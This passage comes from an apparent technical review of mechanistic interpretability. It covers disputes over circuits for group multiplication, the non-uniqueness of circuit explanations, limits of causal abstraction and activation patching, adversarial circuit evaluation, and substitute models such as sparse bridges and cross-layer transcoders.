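Both groups found real patterns in the weights, and Wu and colleagues confirmed both in every network they examined. But both groups mistakenly treated a pattern as a full procedure. Chughtai and colleagues did not explain the ReLU step. Stander and colleagues explained why matching inputs cancel, but many sets of weights would have that property and still do the task badly, for example if most mismatched inputs also nearly cancelled. They also said little about the output weights and nothing about the biases.

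Wu and colleagues found the missing structure by asking which part of a representation each neuron uses. The standard matrices act on a four-dimensional space, where they permute five evenly spaced points, as rotating or reflecting a tetrahedron permutes its four corners. Each neuron uses the positions of two of these points along one direction, which all the neurons in the circuit share. In the chair example, the positions of the five points along this direction are −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4. The network therefore uses numbers from the representation, as Chughtai and colleagues had observed, to check cosets, as Stander and colleagues had observed.

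Chughtai and colleagues had noticed that networks learn the standard representation much more often than another one with matrices of the same size, and the new account also explained why. Wu and colleagues showed that the smallest suitable set has five points for the standard representation and ten for the other. The circuit needs a neuron for every ordered pair of points, so the other representation takes at least 100 neurons instead of 25.

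To verify the account, they used it to try to prove a minimum accuracy for each of 100 trained networks without running every input. Proofs based on cosets alone guaranteed nothing for any of the networks. Proofs based on the new account guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 networks, but nothing for roughly half. A failed proof does not show that an explanation is wrong, because the proof may rest on overly pessimistic assumptions.

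In this case, however, many of the failures corresponded to real differences between the networks. In some networks, the neurons did not all share one direction, and in others, some pairs of points had no neuron. Wu and colleagues claim to understand only about half of the networks. All the networks have a single hidden layer and learned multiplication in the same 120-element group.

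## Whether a behaviour has one right circuit

The dispute over group multiplication became known because two teams studied the same kind of network. When only one team studies a behaviour, a second explanation might pass the same tests without anyone noticing.

Researchers accept an explanation of a network when it meets certain criteria, such as giving the same answers as the network. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) argue in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* that if several incompatible explanations can meet these criteria, then meeting them does not show which one describes the mechanism. The network may still have a single mechanism that stricter tests would identify. The argument also requires the explanations to be incompatible, and two circuits can differ only in unimportant ways.

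### Counting every explanation of a tiny network

Méloux and colleagues trained networks small enough that they could check every possible circuit. One network had two inputs, two layers of three neurons and one output. It learned exclusive-or (XOR), which is 1 when the inputs differ. The team ran each of its circuits with the rest of the network removed and found 85 that always gave the right answer.

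The team then described each circuit in terms of logic gates. A single neuron can fit more than one description. For example, a neuron's activation might be 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when one of them is 1, and 2 when both are. The neuron computes OR if activations of 1 and 2 both count as "true", but AND if only 2 does. The team required each description to be consistent, meaning each gate's value had to follow from the gates before it. The circuits still had an average of 536 descriptions each, or 45,543 in total.

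The median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the team widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, even though they counted only circuits that left out at least 30% of the network. No network had exactly one explanation.

These totals exaggerate the problem in some ways. Two circuits count as different even if they differ by only one connection. A circuit also only had to give the right answers for four combinations of inputs, with a little noise added, and the team did not check whether the full network fails without it. A stricter test would probably reject some of the 85. But the three-unit network discussed earlier shows that two explanations can both pass tests of necessity, completeness and minimality.

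The number of circuits that would explain a behaviour in a language model is hard to estimate. Networks that learned several logic gates at once had fewer explanations for each gate, which suggests that training a network on more tasks reduces the number of alternative explanations for each one. This effect levelled off after about four gates. The team also found 3,209 working circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, but those layers had only three neurons each.

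### Seventy-five circuits for one task

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but researchers can repeat a search and compare the results. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* does this for five models from the open Pythia family, with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights. Each prompt contains five words, a target word, ten unrelated words, then the first five words again. The model should continue with the target, as an induction head would.

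The researchers tested whether models use different circuits to copy rare and common words. They sorted words into four bands by frequency in the training data and added a mixed set as a fifth condition. They ran ACDC, the edge-by-edge search, three times per condition with new words each time, which produced 75 circuits.

In the largest model, two circuits from different bands shared on average 37% of the edges that appeared in either one. Two circuits from the same band shared only 39%, so most of the difference between circuits came from running the search again.

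The researchers then tested whether the differences mattered:

- They took the core of edges found in all five conditions and added edges from one band's circuit. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on that band and by 73.3 on the others.
- A looser core, made of edges found in at least three conditions, closed at least 99% of the accuracy gap between the strict core and the full circuits in every model but the smallest.
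- They copied the residual stream at the last position from a prompt in one band into a prompt in another. In every model but the smallest, the output switched to the first prompt's target at least 94% of the time, about as often as it did within a band.

They call this phantom specialisation, because the circuits look specialised but do the same thing. Other results fit this reading. Removing any one of the 75 circuits cut accuracy to almost zero, which would be surprising if the others were independent ways of doing the task. The heads that do the copying, including the induction heads, were also concentrated in the shared core.

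To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to either copy from the prompt or answer from a memorised table, depending on the first token. In six of these models, ablation had already shown that the two behaviours depended on different parts. Circuits for the same behaviour shared 79% of their edges, while circuits for different behaviours shared 21%. Edges specific to one behaviour did not help with the other.

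The Pythia circuits were not perfectly interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits found on rarer words scored 92% on more common ones, but circuits found on more common words scored only 72% on rarer ones. The researchers attributed this to the rare-word circuits being larger, and the pattern mostly reversed when they repeated the study on subject–verb agreement. Their circuits also treat each attention head as one node, so they would not reveal a head that behaves differently on rare words.

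Many researchers test a circuit by keeping all of a node's outgoing connections if the search selected any of them, which can hide these differences. In the largest model, the strict core was about 12% accurate with only its own connections. Keeping every outgoing connection of its nodes raised accuracy by 85 percentage points, because this added connections outside the core.

### Changing the analysis instead of the words

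*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) found much less agreement between circuits for indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small. Mahale varied seven choices an analyst has to make, including the type of ablation, the counterfactual prompts, the metric and the rule for setting the circuit's size, using only options from published work. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit.

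The median pair of circuits shared 4% of their edges. On average, two circuits were both right or both wrong on 60% of prompts, but some of this agreement happens by chance. For example, two unrelated circuits that are each right 90% of the time will agree on 82% of prompts (0.9² + 0.1²). Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and here it was 0.015. Mahale presents this low agreement as an answer to the idea of phantom specialisation, since interchangeable circuits should succeed and fail on the same prompts.

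Mahale asked whether circuits could support the technical documentation that EU law requires for high-risk AI systems. A program turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers it mainly uses and how widely it is spread. The statements differed for 73% of pairs of circuits. The most common statement placed the behaviour in the early layers, and the next most common placed it in the late layers. Using the same metric throughout reduced disagreement more than fixing any other choice, but the statements still differed for 59% of pairs.

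Differences between the studies explain much of the conflict. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* kept the method fixed and changed the words, and almost all of its circuits kept at least 80% of the model's accuracy. Mahale's circuits ranged from 10 edges (about a third of them) to 10,000 (more than a quarter). About 18% of all pairs combine these two sizes, and the circuits in such a pair share at most 0.1% of their combined edges, even if the smaller lies entirely inside the larger.

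Many of the small circuits also barely did the task. Accuracy rose with circuit size from 51% to 95%, and guessing between the two names would give 50%. A circuit that cannot do the task is not a serious alternative to one that can. Mahale compared circuits found with different ablations, and Miller and colleagues argued that different ablations can amount to asking different questions about the model.

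Differences in size explain only some of the disagreement. Among circuits with the same number of edges, statements about early, middle or late layers differed for 27% of pairs, compared with 38% for random circuits. The circuits' mistakes were nearly unrelated at every size (kappa below 0.05), but the most accurate circuits made few mistakes and agreed on 92% of prompts.

Mahale's results are good evidence that two competent analysts could give contradictory accounts of the same model, but weaker evidence that GPT-2 small has several mechanisms for the task. Showing that it does would require comparing circuits of similar size and accuracy and testing whether the parts that differ are interchangeable.

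### Matching a network to an algorithm

Researchers can start with an algorithm and look for it in the network, instead of finding a circuit and then describing it. In causal abstraction, the formal framework for this approach, an explanation consists of an algorithm with named variables and a map that specifies which activations hold each variable. The explanation is correct if changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect on the output as changing the matching activations in the network.

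Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, applied this to a simple algorithm for IOI. Its one variable records whether the giver is the first or second person named. In "Juana and Kristi found a mango, and Kristi gave it to", the giver is the second, so the algorithm answers with the first name, Juana. Changing the variable to "first" makes the algorithm answer Kristi. In the network, the researchers replace the matching activations with those from a sentence where the first person is the giver, and check whether the network's answer also changes to Kristi. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these swaps in which the network and the algorithm agree.

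A variable may be spread over many neurons, so the researchers first transform a layer's activations with a reversible function φ. They swap some of the transformed numbers and then transform everything back:

h′ = φ⁻¹(φ(h), with the chosen entries taken from φ(s))

Here h is the layer's activations on the original sentence, and s is its activations on the other. Training adjusts φ so that as many swaps as possible give the result the algorithm predicts.

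Sutter and colleagues proved that if φ can be any reversible function, a network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm that gives the same outputs. The proof has several conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as they are for text.
- In every layer, different inputs produce different activations.
- In every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.

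The result holds because φ can carry out the algorithm itself, like an enormous lookup table, whatever the network computes. Because the activations identify the input, φ can compute the algorithm's variables from them and store the values in the chosen entries. After a swap, the inverse function can return activations that lead to the answer the algorithm requires.

Their experiments show that training can find such maps in practice. With a flexible φ, the IOI algorithm almost perfectly matched Pythia models with random weights. These models cannot do the task, so they do not meet the proof's requirement that the network and the algorithm give the same outputs. In a model with 410 million weights, a flexible map scored almost perfectly throughout training, even before the model had learned the task. The scores of linear maps, which can only rotate or reflect the activations, tracked the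 model's progress much more closely.

### What could justify restricting the map

Allowing only simple maps rules out the lookup table, but it does not guarantee a single explanation. Méloux and colleagues only allowed maps that assign each variable to its own group of neurons, and tested just two algorithms on their XOR network. They still found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

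A restriction on the map also needs a reason, because otherwise the choice of map determines the result. The usual reason is the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks store each piece of information along certain directions in the space of activations. Sutter and colleagues point out that this is circular, because researchers want to use causal abstraction to find out how networks store information but have to assume an answer before they can apply it. Other studies have found that networks store some information non-linearly.

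A transformer's design gives some independent support for using linear maps. Each block reads the residual stream through weighted sums, so the next block can directly use anything a linear map finds there. A complicated map might extract information that no later part of the model could recover. An MLP block can decode some non-linear codes, so the design doesn't rule them out, but it gives researchers a reason to ask for evidence that the model decodes them.

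Two checks help with any kind of map. The first is to repeat the search on a network with random weights, much like Cao and colleagues' control for BERT. A high score there means the algorithm comes from the map. The second is to test the map on new material. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on one set of names and tested it on another, its accuracy was low, so it did not capture a general representation of who gives and who receives. Linear maps need these checks too, because they sometimes scored higher than the model itself did on the task.

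### Why the search gives different answers

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) studies why the circuits found by EAP-IG, the usual gradient-based search, vary so much. Earlier work had shown that these circuits change when researchers draw new prompts from the same distribution or reword the prompts.

Part of the problem is that EAP-IG multiplies an average gradient by the total change in an activation, although the activation may change a lot in one of the steps between the two prompts and hardly at all in the others. The team's method, CEAP, multiplies each gradient by the change in that step:

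score = Σₖ (aₖ₊₁ − aₖ) · (∂M/∂a at step k)

Here aₖ is the activation at the start of step k and M is the metric. Suppose an activation rises from 0 to 1 in the first of five steps and then stays there, while the metric rises with it up to 1 and then stops responding. CEAP gives the true effect, 1, while EAP-IG gives 0.2 because the gradient is zero in four of the five steps. When the team drew four samples of 1,000 prompts for the same task, CEAP's circuits overlapped across samples at least as much as EAP-IG's, and often more.

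Even with better scoring, the circuit still changed when the prompt was reworded. The team found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 subject–verb agreement prompts in GPT-2 small. The circuits fell into two groups according to the sentence template, and the groups had almost no overlap. The researchers conclude that models use different circuits for different templates, and that it may be impossible to find a complete circuit for a task because the number of possible templates is unlimited.

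The same was true of OpenAI's weight-sparse models. Circuits for different templates overlapped more in sparser models, but the overlap between circuits for different tasks rose by a similar amount. The greater overlap may therefore mean that the same nodes serve several purposes, not that the model uses one method across templates. Finding a small circuit does not by itself show that it is the only one for a behaviour.

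Low circuit overlap between templates does not prove that the mechanisms differ, as the Pythia experiments showed. Wu, Tonin and Cevher do report one case where the function differed. When they used a circuit from one prompt to push the model towards a plural verb on another prompt, the model moved towards the singular. A systematic test would measure how often this happens.

### Circuits with a stability guarantee

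If repeated searches give different circuits, an obvious response is to keep the parts that keep coming back. In the Pythia study, combining three runs by majority vote raised accuracy by about five percentage points. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, developed this into a method with a mathematical guarantee. It works with any search algorithm:

1. Delete each example in the dataset with probability p, and run the search on what remains.
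2. Repeat this 1,000 times with different random deletions.
3. Keep a component if it reliably appears in more than a share τ of the circuits, and reject it if it is reliably absent from more than that share.
4. Leave out any component that falls in between, and record that its status is undecided.

The guarantee works because a changed example makes no difference when the random deletion removes it. In the main image experiments, p is 0.6 and τ is 0.95. If someone changes one example, the deletion removes it 60% of the time, so a component's share of the votes can fall by at most 40 percentage points. A component that had more than 95% therefore keeps at least 55% and remains in the majority. In general, the decision is safe for up to r added, removed or replaced examples, where r is the largest whole number that satisfies

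pʳ ≥ 1.5 − τ

With these settings r is only 1. Raising p to 0.99 increases r to 59, but the search then uses about one example in a hundred each time, so this only works with a large dataset.

On IOI and Greater-Than in GPT-2 small, the certified circuits matched the perfect accuracy of EAP-IG's circuits with 58% and 75% fewer edges. The image results are harder to interpret. For photographs of a given class, certified circuits in one model were 95% accurate on average, compared with 78% for the full model. On a set of especially difficult photographs, the figures were 94% and 7%. The circuits were therefore often right where the model was wrong, which means they don't closely match its behaviour. The test also used only photographs of the class in question, so a circuit that always output that class would get a perfect score.

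The guarantee applies to changes in the dataset, with the search method and its settings held fixed, and does not cover the choices that Mahale varied. It also cannot show that the model uses the certified circuit, because a method with a consistent bias will make the same mistake on nearly every sample.

### Rivals and restatements

Two explanations are rivals if they make different predictions about the network. A list of edges predicts very little on its own, but an account of how those edges produce the behaviour predicts what will happen under ablations, swaps and new inputs. The Clock and Pizza algorithms are rivals because they predict different scores when two numbers lie on opposite sides of the circle.

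The same kind of test applies to the two readings of the invented XOR neuron. If the neuron computes OR, activations of 1 and 2 both mean "true", so changing one to the other should not affect the answer. If it computes AND, changing 0 to 1 should not affect the answer. If both changes do, neither description is right, and the neuron may be counting its inputs. The consistency test that produced 45,543 explanations did not include such experiments.

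Sometimes two circuits are both right because the network contains both and either can produce the behaviour alone. A complete explanation then has to include both, as the IOI circuit includes the backup name movers. The Pythia circuits do not fit this pattern, because removing any one of them stopped the copying. They look more like one mechanism with many optional connections around it, and each search kept a different subset of those connections.

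Different explanations may also make the same predictions for every input and intervention. Méloux and colleagues compare this to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but predict the same motions. They suggest that researchers could then judge explanations by how well they help predict and control the network. An engineer editing the network needs to choose between two explanations only if they predict different effects from the edit, and an experiment can then distinguish between them.

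## Whether an explanation holds beyond the examples it was built on

An explanation that passes every test on one set of prompts can fail on another in two ways. First, the label on a part may be wrong. In the bracket example, channel 3 might actually track function calls, even though the circuit got every test prompt right. Second, the circuit may not work as described on new inputs. Even if the label is right, another part of the model might override channel 3 in long programs, and the circuit would not explain what the model does there.

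### One neuron, three labels

Researchers often label a neuron by collecting the texts that activate it most and looking for something they share. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues did this for the last layer of BERT in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), using four collections of text. Among Quora questions, neuron 221 responded most to those about the meaning of songs. Its top sentences from Wikipedia began with a date and described an event, while those from novels described people taking out objects such as a business card or a walkie-talkie. A researcher with only one of these collections would have found a clear, plausible label that did not fit the top sentences from the others.

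Pairs of annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences. Both annotators found one in 80% of the sets that most activated a neuron, compared with 14% of randomly chosen sets. On average, a neuron had 2.5 different patterns across four collections of sentences. Annotators also found patterns for random directions in the activation space, at a similar rate of 82%, so a clear pattern is poor evidence that a neuron is a natural unit.

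The main cause is that each collection occupies its own region of BERT's activation space, where similar sentences lie close together. The sentences furthest along any direction therefore tend to be neighbours on the same topic, whether or not the direction represents that topic. Some annotators also saw patterns much more readily than others.

Within a single collection, 23% to 30% of neuron–word pairs showed a steady trend, with the word becoming more or less common as the neuron's activation rose. Only 1.9% showed a steady trend in all four collections, though this is still far more than chance would produce.

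Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing labels on several datasets. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) follows this advice by checking that each neuron's top examples come from at least two parts of a large mixed collection. This check leaves out weaker activations, which the held-out tests of single weights in sparse models cover.

### Patching along a dormant direction

Activation patching intervenes on an activation instead of only observing it, which seems to make it a stronger test of a label. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that patching can give misleading results when researchers patch along a single direction instead of replacing a whole component.

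Suppose a component holds two numbers. The first is 1 on prompt A and −1 on prompt B, but nothing later in the model uses it. Later parts of the model use the second number, and changing it would change the answer, but it is 0 on both prompts. The first number is disconnected and the second is dormant, so the component does not help the model tell A from B.

If a and b are the component's activations on the two prompts, patching from A into B along a direction v of length one gives

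b + ((a − b) · v) v

| Direction | Activations on B after patching | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| First number only, (1, 0) | (1, 0) | None, because nothing reads the first number |
| Second number only, (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | None, because the second number is the same on both prompts |
| Diagonal, (0.71, 0.71) | (0, 1) | The answer changes |

The two prompts differ by (2, 0), which projects to a distance of 1.41 along the diagonal. Moving that far adds 1 to both numbers. The difference in the disconnected number therefore changes the dormant number to a value it never takes on either prompt. To the researcher, the diagonal appears to store the difference between A and B.

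Makelov and colleagues found a case like this in GPT-2 small. They trained a direction in the neurons of one MLP block to encode whether the correct name comes first or second, which the model uses in indirect object identification (IOI). Wang and colleagues had found that this block contributes almost nothing to the task. Patching along the direction nevertheless removed 47% of the logit difference on average. Without the part of the direction that the block's output weights map to zero, the figure fell to 13.5%. Patching the whole block did not reduce the logit difference.

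Such directions are probably common in MLP blocks. This block has 3,072 neurons but writes to only 768 channels, so at least three-quarters of the dimensions of its activation space are disconnected. A direction trained in the residual stream depended much less on its disconnected part. It removed 141% of the logit difference, so the model now tended to give the wrong name a higher logit, and it still removed 128% without that part.

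In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They argue that such directions reflect how networks spread information over many neurons, and that the proposed test can reject a correct explanation. Their example is a toy network from the original paper. For an input x, its three hidden units hold x, 0 and x, and its output is twice the second unit plus the third. Since the second unit is always 0, the third carries the answer. Patching the third unit from an input of 5 into an input of 1 gives an output of 5, but first removing the part of that unit's direction that does not affect the output gives only 1.8.

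This calculation depends on leaving the remaining vector at its shortened length. If the vector is rescaled to length one, as the patching formula requires, the result is 5 again. The diagonal of the first two units also gives 5 after the same treatment, so the test cannot distinguish the good direction from the bad one in this network. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial here, because rotating the hidden units swaps the two directions. In GPT-2, such a rotation would have to mix the MLP block with other components.

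Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak, since the patch changed the model's answer only 4.2% of the time. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components share the signal, so a consistent shift of nearly half matters even if it rarely changes the answer. The objection to a second experiment, on factual recall, is harder to answer. The researchers trained each direction on a single pair of facts, so it may only force one particular answer. Wu and colleagues recommend training on many examples and testing on different ones.

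Patching the whole component is a further check that takes little extra work. If patching one direction has a large effect but patching the whole component has none, either the direction is dormant in normal use or something else in the component cancels its effect. In both cases, the result of patching the direction is not enough evidence for its label.

### Simplified models on unfamiliar data

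The second kind of failure occurs on new inputs. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested for it using two-layer transformers trained on sequences of balanced brackets. The sequences had 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep, and the models had to choose the right type of closing bracket. The test sets contained familiar arrangements with different bracket types, new arrangements, and deeper nesting.

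The researchers simplified a model by keeping only the directions along which the second attention head's queries and keys varied most. With four directions, the simplified model nearly always made the same prediction as the original on familiar arrangements. On new arrangements, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model often disagreed with it.

The head uses nesting depth to find the most recent unmatched bracket. The strongest directions seem to capture coarse information, such as whether the depth is odd or even, and lose finer distinctions that matter more on new arrangements. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) shows a similar effect in another small network. Keeping the two strongest directions preserved an easy feature perfectly, but a harder feature stayed at chance until the researchers kept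 at least four. How much an activation varies is therefore an unreliable guide to how much the model's behavior depends on it.

A simplification can also make a model look better than it is. When Friedman and colleagues forced the head to put all its attention on the highest-scoring token, the simplified model matched the original on every test set except the one with deeper nesting, where it did slightly better than the original's accuracy of about 75%.

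The researchers found similar gaps in four-layer models trained on Java code. Simplified heads matched the originals less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. Deeper nesting within Java made no clear difference. The gap was largest for names that had appeared earlier in the code. Simplifying one head, which behaved like an induction head, reduced agreement on these names to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in the other languages.

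### The worst cases of published circuits

Circuit explanations can fail even on ordinary new inputs. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, looked for the prompts on which three published circuits differ most from the full model. They ablated the rest of the model by resampling. The table gives the KL divergence between each circuit's output and the full model's for a million pairs of prompts, matched as in the original datasets.

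| Task | Average | 99th percentile | Worst found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-Than | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| IOI | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
| Python documentation | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 |

If the model were certain of its answer, a divergence of 8.83 would mean the circuit gave that answer a probability of about 0.015%. The prompts behind such failures look ordinary. In one, Stephen and Jacob have fun at a house and Jacob gives someone a necklace. The model correctly predicts "Stephen", while the circuit strongly favours "Jacob". The Greater-Than circuit had no comparable failures, and its top answers were valid years even in its ten worst cases.

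Many of the bad IOI prompts involve romantic gifts. A kiss, a necklace or a ring appears in eight of the ten worst-matched cases, although these are only three of the eight objects in the dataset. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso speculate that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts, but did not identify any.

Their main experiment was harsher because any prompt could supply the replacement activations, including one with a different object and place. The average divergence for IOI rose to 5.15. They consider the test fair because the object and place have no role in Wang and colleagues' description. But interference from the replacement can look like a failure on the input. In seven of the ten worst cases for Python documentation, the replacement came from a single prompt, which had a parameter called `file`. The circuit tended to answer `file`, even though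 that word did not appear in the prompt it was completing.

Finding rare failures takes many prompts. A test with 100 prompts has a 37% chance of missing a failure that affects one prompt in a hundred. According to uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, about 1,050 independent samples are enough to be 95% confident that the sample's 99.5th percentile is at least as high as the true 99th percentile. The worst case in the sample may still be much less severe than the worst possible case.

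### How an average hides them

GPT-2 small makes so few mistakes on IOI that a circuit can fail to reproduce most of them and still score highly. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) generated 100,000 prompts, of which the model got 884 wrong. With mean ablation, Wang and colleagues' circuit gave the same answer as the model on 99.5% of the prompts the model got right, but on only 15.2% of those the model got wrong. The circuit agreed with the model on 98.8% of all prompts. A rule that always gave the right name would agree on 99.1%, even though it would reproduce none of the model's mistakes.

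Circuits from ACDC, EAP-IG and Edge Pruning also matched only 11% to 42% of the model's mistakes. All three searches had used the model's full output, including its errors, as their target. Giving mistakes half the total weight in an ACDC search raised agreement on them from 9% to 37%, but lowered agreement on correct answers from 99% to 91%.

Circuits may match fewer of a model's mistakes than its correct answers partly because models tend to make mistakes when two answers are nearly tied, and a small discrepancy in the circuit can then change the result. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared mistakes with correct answers that were equally close to a tie. This narrowed the gap on several tasks but did not remove it for IOI. The gap is also not universal, since one EAP-IG circuit for Python documentation matched 69% of the model's mistakes and 66% of its correct answers.

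The team then searched for parts to add to Wang and colleagues' circuit. Restoring 63 more combinations of attention head and position raised agreement on mistakes from 14% to 75% on a separate test set and lowered agreement on correct answers by only 0.4 percentage points. Random additions of the same kind raised agreement on mistakes to at most 41%.

Some of the restored heads carry information about the object. When the researchers replaced this information with its value from a prompt about a snack, the circuit returned to the right name in 107 of the 137 cases where it had newly reproduced a mistake. The object therefore affects the predicted name on at least some prompts, as the failures with romantic gifts had suggested, but the experiment does not show which property of the object matters.

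### Families of prompts

An average can also combine several mechanisms. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traced a separate circuit for each IOI prompt that a model answered correctly. The method works backwards from the answer. For each attention head, it looks for the signals that make the head attend to a particular token. A signal is what one earlier component writes along one direction that the head reads. The method removes the most influential signals until the attention drops below a threshold, then repeats the process for the heads that sent them.

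In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two families, depending on whether the correct name came first or second. In Pythia-160M, they fell into more families, which depended on the wording of the sentence. A description based on one sentence template could therefore be adequate for GPT-2 small but misleading for Pythia-160M.

The two families in GPT-2 share many parts, including head 9.9, one of the main name movers, but these parts receive different signals in each family. After "Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four earlier heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair, and head 9.9 uses that mark to find the name. When the right name comes first, the mark doesn't help, and head 9.9 relies on more general signals about parallel structure. A diagram of only the heads would not show this difference.

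The descriptions of these signals are tentative, because a language model wrote them and only 63% of those for GPT-2 passed a test against random text. Different circuits also don't always mean different mechanisms. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found that circuits for rare and common words were largely interchangeable, and it recommends running each circuit on every condition before concluding that the model processes the conditions differently. But its circuits represent each attention head as a single node, so they could not show the differences in signals that Franco and colleagues found.

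### Predicting the answer before running the model

A good test of an explanation is to predict from its description of the circuit what the full model will do on new inputs, write the prediction down, and only then run the model. Running the circuit on the new inputs tests whether it contains the right parts, but not whether the description of what they do is correct.

The prediction must also be one that could easily fail. GPT-2 small gets almost every IOI prompt right, so predicting a correct answer provides almost no evidence about the circuit. OpenAI's researchers ran a better test when they used their bracket circuit to predict two kinds of mistake. Another good test uses inputs for which two possible rules give different answers, such as the same-gender prompts that exposed false circuits in Drori's models.

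Wang and colleagues' description gives the object no role, so it predicts that changing "bone" to "snack" will not change which name the model prefers. To test this, a researcher could fix the sentences, the number of trials and the share of changed answers that would count against the description before running the model. Reporting results separately for each template, and for prompts the model gets right and wrong, would keep good results on many easy prompts from hiding failures on a few difficult ones. A neuron's label can be tested by using it to predict which inputs will activate the neuron. Someone who had labelled BERT's neuron 221 from Quora questions would have wrongly predicted which Wikipedia sentences activate it.

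Tests on new prompts of the same kind can show that a circuit found on one narrow task is sufficient and necessary for that task, under the ablation used. The explanation can be extended to other kinds of input if it correctly predicts what the full model does on them.

The same evidence does not establish what the parts do on other inputs. A head that copies names in IOI sentences may do something else in a recipe or a computer program. The evidence also cannot rule out that the model has another way of doing the task, one that these prompts never trigger. To claim that the circuit works in other languages, or that editing it will be harmless in ordinary use, researchers need to test it on inputs of that kind.

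## Explaining a model through a simpler substitute

The large models in everyday use are dense, and training sparse models to replace them would take too much compute. Researchers who want a readable circuit for a dense model therefore often build a substitute, find the circuit there, and conclude that the original works the same way. That conclusion assumes that the substitute reaches its answers by the same steps as the original.

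Matching outputs cannot establish that a substitute computes them the same way as the original model. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, gives the example of sorting algorithms, which can put a list in the same order by quite different procedures. Two sorting programs could differ much less if their memory also had to match after every step. Researchers therefore train most substitutes to match the original's internal activations as well as its outputs.

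### Bridges between a sparse and a dense model

Gao and colleagues trained a weight-sparse model alongside an existing dense one and placed a bridge between them before every attention and MLP block. Each bridge has an encoder, which turns the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and a decoder, which does the reverse. The decoder is a linear map. The encoder is a linear map followed by a step that keeps only the largest values. The training loss has three parts:

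- The ordinary pretraining loss, so that the sparse model learns to predict code.
- A translation error, which measures how well each encoder predicts the sparse activations from the dense ones, and how well each decoder does the opposite.
- A hybrid-run loss. A hybrid run starts in one model, crosses a bridge at a single point and finishes in the other. The loss is the KL divergence between its output and the dense model's.

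The hybrid runs push the sparse model toward computing information in the same order as the dense model. If the dense model identified the type of quotation mark in layer 2 and the sparse model did so only in layer 3, a run that switched from the sparse model to the dense one after layer 2 would lack that information. But the two models could still do different calculations inside a block.

Because the decoder is linear, each sparse channel corresponds to a fixed direction in the dense model's activations. Lowering a channel by 2, for example, means adding −2 times its direction to the activations. Gao and colleagues used this to steer a four-layer dense model in two experiments.

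In one experiment, they gave both models a double-quoted string. In the sparse model, they took a channel that separates double-quoted from single-quoted strings, set it to its single-quote value and carried the change across the bridge to the dense model. The dense model's probability of closing with a single quote rose steeply. The other experiment used a channel that is strongly negative on lines beginning with `if`, `while` or `except`, which end in a colon. The prompt ended in `return True`, which should be followed by a new line. Moving the channel towards its value for `while True` made the dense model more likely to write a colon, but the effect was weaker than in the first experiment.

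These results show that the sparse model can help locate directions that affect the dense model's output, but not that the dense model produces or uses those directions through the same circuit. Makelov and colleagues' dormant directions show that steering can work along a direction the model doesn't normally use. The work covers two hand-picked channels and one small model, and Gao and colleagues call it preliminary. They suggest training bridged models on narrow but important kinds of text, such as those involving deception or refusal, because covering everything a leading model does would take too many resources.

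### Replacing MLP blocks with transcoders

Another kind of substitute keeps most of the original model and replaces only its MLP blocks. A transcoder takes a block's input and predicts its output using many features, few of which are active at once. It approximates the block's computation, rather than re-expressing activations at one place as a sparse autoencoder does. This makes it easy to trace one feature's effect on the next, because the path no longer runs through the MLP's own neurons. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) applied transcoders to models with up to 1.4 billion parameters.

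At Anthropic, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a cross-layer version, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. If x(l) is the stream at layer l, the features a(l) and the predicted MLP output ŷ(l) are

a(l) = JumpReLU(E(l) x(l))
ŷ(l) = D(1→l) a(1) + D(2→l) a(2) + … + D(l→l) a(l)

JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. Training adjusts the matrices E and D to minimise the error in ŷ plus a penalty for active features.

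The largest version for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token. When it replaced all the MLP blocks, the resulting model's most likely next token matched the original's on half of the test prompts. The test excluded prompts that were easy for the original model or that it got wrong. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, the largest version had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token.

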